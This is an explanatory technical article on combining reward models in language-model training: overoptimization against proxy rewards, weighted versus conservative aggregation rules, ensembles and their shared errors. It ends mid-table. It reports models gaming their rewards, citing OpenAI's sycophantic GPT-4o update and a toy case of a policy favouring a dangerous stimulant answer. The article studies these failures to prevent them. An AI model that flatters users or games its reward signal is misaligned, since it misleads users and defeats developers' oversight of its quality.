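# Conservative and multi-objective reward aggregation in language model training

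## How a secondary objective is lost when a language model is trained on rewards

Conservative and multi-objective reward aggregation is a family of methods for combining the scores used to train a language model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a second model scores them, and an algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers want several qualities at once, but the algorithm can only raise one number, so the scores must be combined into a single reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a faulty ChatGPT update, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of behavior, and whether users like the answer. Multi-objective methods set how much of one quality a response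 may give up for another. When a score may be wrong, conservative methods usually take the lowest plausible value.

A secondary objective is any quality other than the one that dominates the reward. The standard example is safety when the reward is based mostly on helpfulness. Training can lose a secondary objective in two different ways, and fixing one does little to fix the other.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

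Developers train a reward model on preference pairs. In each pair, a person or another AI model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among human annotators at only 60 to 75 percent. The reward model is a language model with its output layer changed to return one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

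The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores gives a 73 percent probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. The probability and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither. A score of zero therefore has no meaning until someone defines it, and separately trained reward models need not share a scale. Both facts matter when a rule compares safety with helpfulness.

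The language model in training is called the policy, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution π over responses. The same model before reinforcement learning is the reference policy, π₀. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. The charge is called the KL penalty. It exists because the reward model saw responses like those of π₀ and may score unfamiliar text badly. The objective has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives as

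π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a normalizer that makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, maximizing the objective amounts to minimizing the divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus a term in Z that the policy cannot affect. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the ideal policy is the reference policy, reweighted. If one response scores 0.5 above another and β is 0.1, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

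In practice, training only approximates this optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, subtracts the KL penalty from their scores, and makes the better ones more likely, clipping the objective to keep each update small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines which responses the update makes more likely and by how much. Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which makes best-of-n convenient for experiments. The divergence is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

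### Overoptimization and the gold-model experiment

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. If training optimizes a language model too heavily against it, the score can keep rising while the quality it should measure falls, which researchers call overoptimization. This is difficult to measure directly because people would have to label new outputs at each level of optimization.

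Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelers by replacing them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 series policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, which had no KL penalty in most runs. They used the gold model's scores to measure the actual effect of the optimization.

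The proxy score climbed throughout. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a measures the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

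One riddle from their samples makes the abstraction concrete. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best answer out of 10, by the proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy preferred an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. At n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, and the gold model liked it.)

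Why should quality rise before it falls? An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes 60 percent acceptability with 40 percent of a spurious feature; let that feature be 1 for the rare third response and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Putting them into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

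| Policy | Probability of each response | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.78, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.14, 0.00, 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Strong optimization moves probability to the one response that the reward model overrates. The error was there from the start, but the reference policy produced that response only one time in fifty, so a validation set of ordinary responses would hardly have revealed it.

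Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Under reinforcement learning, coefficient a stayed roughly constant and coefficient b shrank as the reward model grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and making four passes over the same data made no difference to the gold score. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

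The most surprising result was that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Coste and colleagues later repeated the design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 25 percent of the labels deliberately flipped. With a single reward model, a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but considerably reduced final quality.

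The experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. It cannot detect cases where the labels differ from what people want.

### Whether the effect persists

These models are old and small by now, but the same pattern appears in newer ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO. The reward came from a judge model that checked each response against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer graded the same policies on prompts from a different source. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5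 points. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores by a constant, so it could not explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose. They concede that this comparison alone does not rule out another explanation, that the stronger judge's errors changed along with the policy.

Legal questions permit a cleaner check because their answers are right or wrong. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a GRPO run raised its proxy reward while accuracy on 320 held-out questions dropped by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The responses also gained citations and legal phrasing, and grew by 86 words on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) documented the problem even in methods that drop the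 reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs.

The curve does not appear with every inaccurate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that is off by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks every response correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor responses that optimization can reach.

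How far a language model can safely be optimized against a learned reward depends on the amount of preference data, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In its theoretical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Raising K beyond roughly log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization. The paper tests the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted √log M curve fit well, although a log M curve fit about as well for the smallest proxy. Collecting more data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled responses and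 did not train a policy, so the exact KL limit may not carry over to PPO or GRPO.

### Mismeasured and sacrificed objectives

The failures described so far involve one objective and a faulty measure of it. We call such an objective "mismeasured". With several objectives, training can also fail when every reward is accurate, because the model can get a higher combined reward by giving up one of the objectives. We call an objective lost in this way "sacrificed".

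Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, drew a similar distinction in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some of their faulty rewards measured the wrong thing. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for high average speed, as a stand-in for short commutes, learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway. This sped up the traffic already there but left other cars stranded on the ramp. Other rewards included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. In their main comparison, the true reward dropped for four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing and one of the four misweighted ones. Nine rewards in toy environments are not enough to establish how often each kind of error lowers the true reward, and in the Atari game, longer training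 on a misweighted reward eventually lowered it too.

An example with two responses shows how training a language model can sacrifice an objective. Suppose a user asks for the fastest way to lose weight. Response P describes a sound diet. Response Q adds a dangerous dose of a stimulant and answers the question more fully. Assume the scores for helpfulness and safety are exactly accurate, with P = (1.0, 1.0) and Q = (1.3, −1.0).

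| Rule | P | Q | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × helpfulness + 0.1 × safety | 1.00 | 1.07 | Q |
| The lower of the two scores | 1.0 | −1.0 | P |
| Helpfulness, provided safety is at least 0 | 1.0 | excluded | P |

Under the weighted sum, 0.3 points of extra helpfulness can outweigh a loss of 2 points of safety. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on helpfulness, Q scores 1.3 − 2.3w and P scores 1.0, so Q wins whenever w is below about 0.13. This happens without any error in the reward models, because the choice of weights determines how much extra helpfulness makes up for a loss of safety.

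Optimization magnifies the small margin of 0.07. Suppose P and Q are the only possible responses and the reference policy chooses Q 5 percent of the time. Under the formula for the ideal policy, Q's share rises to about 10 percent with β = 0.1 and to 98 percent with β = 0.01. In a group that is half P and half Q, GRPO discards the size of the margin, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every Q an advantage of +1 and every P an advantage of −1, whether the margin is 0.07 or 7.

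An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained to estimate the same quality, does not prevent this. Five accurate safety models would all score Q at −1.0, so their minimum and average would also be −1.0, and the weighted sum would still be 1.07. Ensembles help only when an objective is mismeasured, and only if at least one member avoids the error.

A floor and a minimum rule both tolerate some error in the scores they receive, though in different amounts, and neither detects it. If the safety model wrongly gave Q a score of 0.2, Q would pass the floor and win on helpfulness. The minimum rule would still pick P until the mistaken safety score passed 1.0.

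No aggregation rule protects an objective that has no reward. If a third response scored 1.1 on both helpfulness and safety but cited a medical trial that never took place, all three rules in the table would choose it, because nothing in the reward measures accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a system optimizes some of the attributes that a person values, and limited resources force trade-offs among all of them. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because the system could otherwise lower it further and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. A language model trained with a KL penalty stops well short of that extreme, and unrewarded qualities sometimes improve along with rewarded ones, but nothing in the reward prevents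 the unrewarded ones from getting worse.

The update that OpenAI withdrew seems to involve both a sacrificed objective and a faulty measure of quality. On April 25, 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That fits the first problem. The user ratings fit the second, because they can favor agreeable answers over good ones. OpenAI called its assessment early and published no experiment separating the causes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

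### The choices, in order

A developer who wants to preserve a secondary objective during training must make a series of decisions. These have a natural order, because early mistakes are hard to repair later.

1. **Which qualities get a reward of their own.** Anything left out depends on luck and on the KL penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising the reward as training proceeds can recover value that a fixed, incomplete reward would lose, so the list need not be final.

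2. **How far to trust each reward model.** The training loss on ordinary responses is weak evidence, because a policy under pressure produces unusual ones. Where the doubt is serious, a developer can train an ensemble and use its lowest score, or its average minus a charge for disagreement.

3. **What the numbers mean.** Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero and no common scale. A floor of 0 on safety makes sense only if somebody has arranged for 0 to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe, and taking the lower of two scores makes sense only if a point of safety and a point of helpfulness are comparable.

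4. **Whether one quality may pay for another.** If a little less brevity is acceptable in return for more detail, a weighted sum expresses that. If no amount of helpfulness should buy a dangerous answer, the rule has to be of another type, such as a minimum, an order of priority or a limit on harm.

5. **How hard to optimize.** The coefficient β, the number of training steps and the n in best-of-n all govern this. The work of Aouad and colleagues suggests setting the budget by the amount of preference data, and the curves of Gao and colleagues suggest watching for the peak.

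6. **How to find out what was lost.** The check has to come from outside the training reward, and it has to cover each objective separately. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good and the users in its trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought that its behavior felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

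## Combining several reward models of one objective

Developers can guard against overoptimization by training an ensemble of reward models and lowering the reward of responses on which their scores disagree. Picking the single model with the lowest validation loss is not a reliable alternative. When Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, the one with the highest validation loss caused no overoptimization, while others did.

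The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune k copies of one pretrained model on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights of the output layer and the order in which the model sees the pairs.
2. Put the scores on a common footing, so that a score of 1 for a given prompt means the same in every model.
3. Score each response with all k models and combine the scores into one reward.
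4. Train the policy on the combined reward with PPO or GRPO and a small KL penalty, or use the combined reward in best-of-n.

### Three rules on one example

For a given prompt and response, let r₁, …, rₖ be the k scores. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

Mean: m = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

Worst-case optimization (WCO): the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): m − λ · v, where v = ((r₁ − m)² + … + (rₖ − m)²) / k

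The variance v measures how much the models disagree, and the coefficient λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose that five models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.2, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, −1.2 | |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 | B |
| WCO | 0.9 | −1.2 | A |
| Variance | 0.004 | 1.7 | |
| UWO with λ = 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.55 | A |

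B has the higher mean because four models rate it about a point above A. The fifth model gives it −1.2, and WCO uses only that score. Under UWO the choice depends on λ. The two rewards are equal when 1.4 − 1.7λ = 1.0 − 0.004λ, or λ ≈ 0.24. B has the higher reward below that value, and A above it.

We can't tell from the ten scores whether the four models or the fifth is right about B. If the fifth has detected an invented quotation that the others missed, the mean rewards a faulty response. If the fifth is wrong, WCO gives up a better response. WCO protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but a single model that underrates a good response can make WCO reject it. The mean has the opposite weakness, since it rises by one point if one of the five models gives a 6 where it should give a 1.

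A less obvious defect of UWO is that raising one model's score can lower the combined reward. Variance penalizes high outliers as well as low ones, so this happens once the score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. If the fifth model's score for A rose from 1.0 to 6.0 and the others stayed the same, UWO with λ = 0.5 would fall from 0.998 to about 0. That drop may be reasonable if the 6.0 is suspect, but UWO would also penalize a response for a real improvement that only one model can detect.

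### Why the scores need a common zero

The example assumes that a 1.0 from one model means the same as a 1.0 from another. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this, because r(x, y) + C(x) fits the preference pairs as well as r(x, y) for any function C of the prompt x. Each seed can lead to a different C(x), which can be large for one prompt and small for another.

Suppose the fifth model adds 4 to the score of every response to this prompt. It still scores A 2.2 points higher than B, but the scores are now 5.0 and 2.8.

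| | Response A | Response B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.2 | B |
| WCO | 0.9 | 1.9 | B |
| UWO with λ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 2.15 | B |

WCO and UWO have both switched to B, even though no model has changed its preference. The fifth model still scores B below A, but its score for B no longer stands out from the other models' scores, and the models now appear to disagree about A instead. The mean still favors B by 0.4. The constants don't affect this gap because they average to a single number that is the same for every response to the prompt. GRPO removes that number anyway when it subtracts the group's mean.

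Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, concluded that a minimum or a median is meaningless if the models have different constants. With large differences, the minimum always comes from the model with the lowest constant and the median from the one in the middle, so that the ensemble amounts to a single model. Their solution adds a term to the training loss of each pair:

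−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Adding a constant to both leaves the first term unchanged, so the second term sets the constant, and it is smallest when the two scores sum to zero. If A and B were a training pair, the fifth model's scores of 5.0 and 2.8 would move toward 1.1 and −1.1, keeping their gap of 2.2. Eisenstein and colleagues used η = 0.01. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would drive the sums away from zero. It has to be a penalty, as in the loss above.) A small η is safer because a prompt may have several pairs of different quality, and the term shrinks the real differences between them. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses the same penalty in its ensemble loss.

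Developers often standardize each reward model's scores by subtracting the model's average over a whole dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that this does not remove the model's offsets on individual prompts. For example, if a model adds 4 on half the prompts and subtracts 4 on the other half, its average offset is zero, so subtracting the average removes neither offset.

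Each prompt needs its own correction. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fixes the constant by assuming that the average reward over responses to each prompt is zero, before taking the minimum over its ensemble. A developer with finished reward models can do something similar by sampling responses from the reference policy and subtracting each model's average over them. The sample should be large. If it contained only A and B, centering would make each model's score for B the negative of its score for A. Both responses would then have the same variance, and UWO would choose B, as the mean does.

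Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", do not have this problem, because the labels fix the zero point. Coste and colleagues trained on pairs of responses and do not describe a centering step. Their five models started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so their constants may have been close, but they do not report checking this.

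### One formula behind the three rules

The mean, WCO and UWO look like separate inventions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one problem. Treat the k scores as equally likely values of the true reward. An imaginary adversary can change their probabilities from 1/k to q₁, …, qₖ in order to lower the expected reward, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

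minimize Σ qᵢ rᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(k qᵢ), with the qᵢ summing to 1

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best qᵢ is proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), so low scores gain weight. Let C be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the k models. Then log(k qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log C. When this goes back into the total, the terms with rᵢ cancel and only −β log C remains:

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the models. Mathematical finance has a name for this quantity, the entropic risk measure. For response B with β = 1, the adversary puts 87 percent of the probability on the fifth model. This lowers the expected reward to −0.763 and costs 1.027 in divergence, for a total of 0.264.

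The mean and WCO are the two ends of this formula. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change the probabilities, and the result is the mean. For small β, it helps to take the lowest score out of the average:

pessimistic reward = r_min − β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−(rᵢ − r_min)/β) )

The average inside the logarithm lies between 1/k and 1, so the correction to r_min lies between 0 and β log k. The correction vanishes as β approaches zero, leaving r_min, the reward that WCO uses.

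UWO comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

pessimistic reward = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, and UWO with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. For other distributions, it is an approximation that omits the later terms. The scores of B are far from normal, with four close together and one much lower, so the approximation is inaccurate for B, as the table shows.

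| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact reward of B | UWO reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.04 | −7.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −1.18 | −83.6 |

At β = 1, UWO gives B too high a reward because it does not account for how far the fifth score lies below the others. At β = 0.1 it gives −7.1, although no model rated B below −1.2. The exact reward always lies between the lowest score and the mean, but UWO falls below B's lowest score when β is under about 0.33. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same fault with ten models, two of which flag a suspect response. Adding the third term does not fix the approximation, because at β = 1 it would lower B's reward from 0.55 to about 0.00, well below the exact value.

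The derivation shows what each rule assumes. The mean is right if uncertainty about the reward does not matter, or if the KL penalty is so heavy that the policy can hardly exploit that uncertainty. WCO is right if a reward model may be wrong by any amount in any direction. UWO requires the scores to be roughly normally distributed and their variance to track the models' actual error.

Five models estimate that variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71 percent with five models and 47 percent with ten. Reducing it to 20 percent would take 51 models. With so few models, the definition of variance also matters. Hahami and colleagues divide the squared deviations by k − 1, while Coste and colleagues divide by k. Dividing by k − 1 raises B's variance to 2.125, lowers its UWO reward at λ = 0.5 from 0.55 to 0.34, and moves the point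 where the choice flips to λ ≈ 0.19. The variance of five scores is 25 percent larger under this definition, so a coefficient tuned with one definition gives the wrong penalty under the other.

Higher terms of the series are even harder to estimate, so Hahami and colleagues recommend stopping at the variance and using λ = 1/(2β) by default, with β taken from the KL penalty in training. They avoid the exact formula because estimating it from a few models biases it upward and, at small β, a single low score dominates it. Their default is hard to accept at the KL coefficients that developers use. Coste and colleagues got good results with β = 0.01, which would make λ 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues say that the adversary's β need not equal the one in the KL penalty, but then λ still has to be tuned. Their paper is a derivation and reports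 no training runs.

The same paper also shows that uncertainty can raise a reward. Treating the ideal policy as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, gives the formula β log E[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1, B then scores 1.84, above its mean. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 would choose A 30 percent of the time under this optimistic formula, 40 percent under the mean and 68 percent under the pessimistic formula. Probability theory alone does not determine which formula to use. The argument for pessimism is that optimization searches for high scores, so it finds overrated responses more often than underrated ones.

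### The experiment by Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in their gold-model experiment. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters each in most experiments and 7 million or 1.3 billion in others. All five were trained on the full dataset with different seeds and reached 60 to 75 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

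For best-of-n, the researchers went up to n = 12,500. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization with either version of the labels. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average result of optimizing a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it. (The abstract gives the maximum as 70 percent.)

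These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the answer selected by WCO higher than the one selected by a single reward model on 58.3 percent of prompts. The win rate was 58.2 percent for UWO and 57.8 percent for the mean, so on this measure the conservative rules had practically no advantage over averaging. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72.3 percent for the mean and 73.8 percent for UWO.

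The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. After training with noisy labels, policies trained with UWO beat those trained on a single reward model 59.0 percent of the time with the smallest reward models and 63.1 percent with the largest. Policies trained with the mean did so 50.8 and 56.2 percent of the time. Each figure is uncertain by three or four percentage points because individual reward models differ, but UWO did better than the mean at both sizes.

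Without a KL penalty, worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of the coefficient needed with a single reward model, prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality. When the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward with noisy labels, the best coefficient was 0.1. These results support combining a conservative ensemble with a light KL penalty. The penalty constrains the policy everywhere, while the ensemble constrains it mainly where the reward models disagree.

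During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20 percent under UWO with λ = 0.1. So the policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that some models rated much higher than others, and even a small variance penalty largely stopped this. In further runs, the ensembles remained stable when PPO continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, and they still helped when 35 percent of the labels were wrong.

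A high gold score did not guarantee accurate answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The UWO policy gave a shorter and more readable answer, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. The airport is south of Seattle and much closer.

Coste and colleagues called for replication on other datasets and with larger models. At about the same time, Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but often did not eliminate it.

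### Choosing the rule, the number of models and the coefficients

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared rules for combining reward models, and their results favor the mean. They trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, combined the scores of five models at a time, and selected the highest-scoring of 64 summaries. The models in each ensemble were pretrained separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy.

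| Rule | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

Using an ensemble improved results by several points, while the choice of rule made a difference of two at most. The conservative rules did better only with the smallest models, which Eisenstein and colleagues took as a sign that small reward models vary more. These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Coste and colleagues, who mostly used even smaller reward models, deliberately corrupted the labels, and raised n to 12,500. The mean is a reasonable choice when the reward models are large, the labels fairly clean and the optimization mild. UWO or WCO becomes more attractive as the members get noisier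 or the optimization gets stronger. All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, so they provide little evidence of how much the choice matters for a modern reward model.

Coste and colleagues found that increasing the number of reward models from three to four gave a noticeable gain, while a fifth added little. Correlation between the models' errors explains the diminishing returns. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, averaging k models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ reduces the error variance only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and no number to more than 2. An error that all the models share causes no disagreement, so WCO and UWO do not correct for it.

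WCO also becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85s below the true value, the lowest of five 1.16s below, and the lowest of ten 1.54s below. With the mean and UWO, adding members gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity.

Every added model also has to score every response in training. *RewardUQ* lists less demanding designs that share one language model and train only several small output heads or several adapters (small sets of additional weights). In its comparison, the size of the reward model and the model it was trained from affected accuracy and calibration more than other design choices did. Most earlier work started from a general pretrained model, and *RewardUQ* suggests that a model already tuned for judging responses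 would have been better. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore check whether a better starting model would help more than adding a sixth or seventh reward model.

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, but a value chosen for one set of reward models does not transfer to models with a different spread of scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking. It therefore makes sense to set λ only after fixing the scale of the rewards, and to check on a sample of responses how often UWO gives a reward below every member's score. If that happens often, λ is too large for the approximation behind UWO.

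Disagreement among reward models can also adjust the KL penalty instead of the reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured 2-billion-parameter reward models, which gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Their version of PPO keeps the mean score as the reward and multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of its scores, so the policy stays closest to the reference policy where the models disagree most. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, eighty times with this method and eighty times with ordinary PPO. Judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, 5 percent of the variance-aware runs ended up worse than the reference policy, compared with 29 percent of the ordinary runs. The difference in average reward was not statistically significant. Some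 of the added safety may come from staying closer to the reference policy overall. Their theoretical comparison, for instance, gives the variance-aware policy no more room to depart from the reference policy than the ordinary one. For a developer who can afford only one training run, a lower chance of a bad result is valuable even if the average stays the same.

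## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

Conservative rules cannot correct an error that every reward model makes. If five models each give a bad response a score of 2.0, the lowest score is also 2.0 and the variance is zero, so WCO and UWO both give the response a reward of 2.0, the same as the mean.

Near agreement has almost the same effect. Write the score from model i as

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ

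where r* is the true quality, b is the error common to all the models, and eᵢ is the error peculiar to model i. Suppose that r* is −1.0, b is 3.0, and the eᵢ run from −0.2 to 0.2, so that the scores are 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. WCO gives 1.8. The variance is 0.02, so UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 1.99. The common error b raises every score and the mean by the same amount, which leaves the variance unchanged. Bringing UWO down to −1.0 would take λ = 150, and a coefficient that large would also reject good responses over trivial disagreements. An ensemble protects the policy only to the extent that its members make different errors.

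### Where the diversity comes from

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured the diversity of different kinds of ensemble. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text each copy saw. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

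The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary held-out pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimization revealed differences that were not visible in these results. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above the average for a random summary. The gain was only 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points when scored by models with a different one. Comparison with separately pretrained models therefore revealed an overestimate of about 0.53 points, less than half of which was detectable using models from the same pretraining.

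The table shows how this affected the quality of the selected responses, measured as their percentage win rate over the starting policy according to a larger reward model. The ensembles use the mean of five models.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
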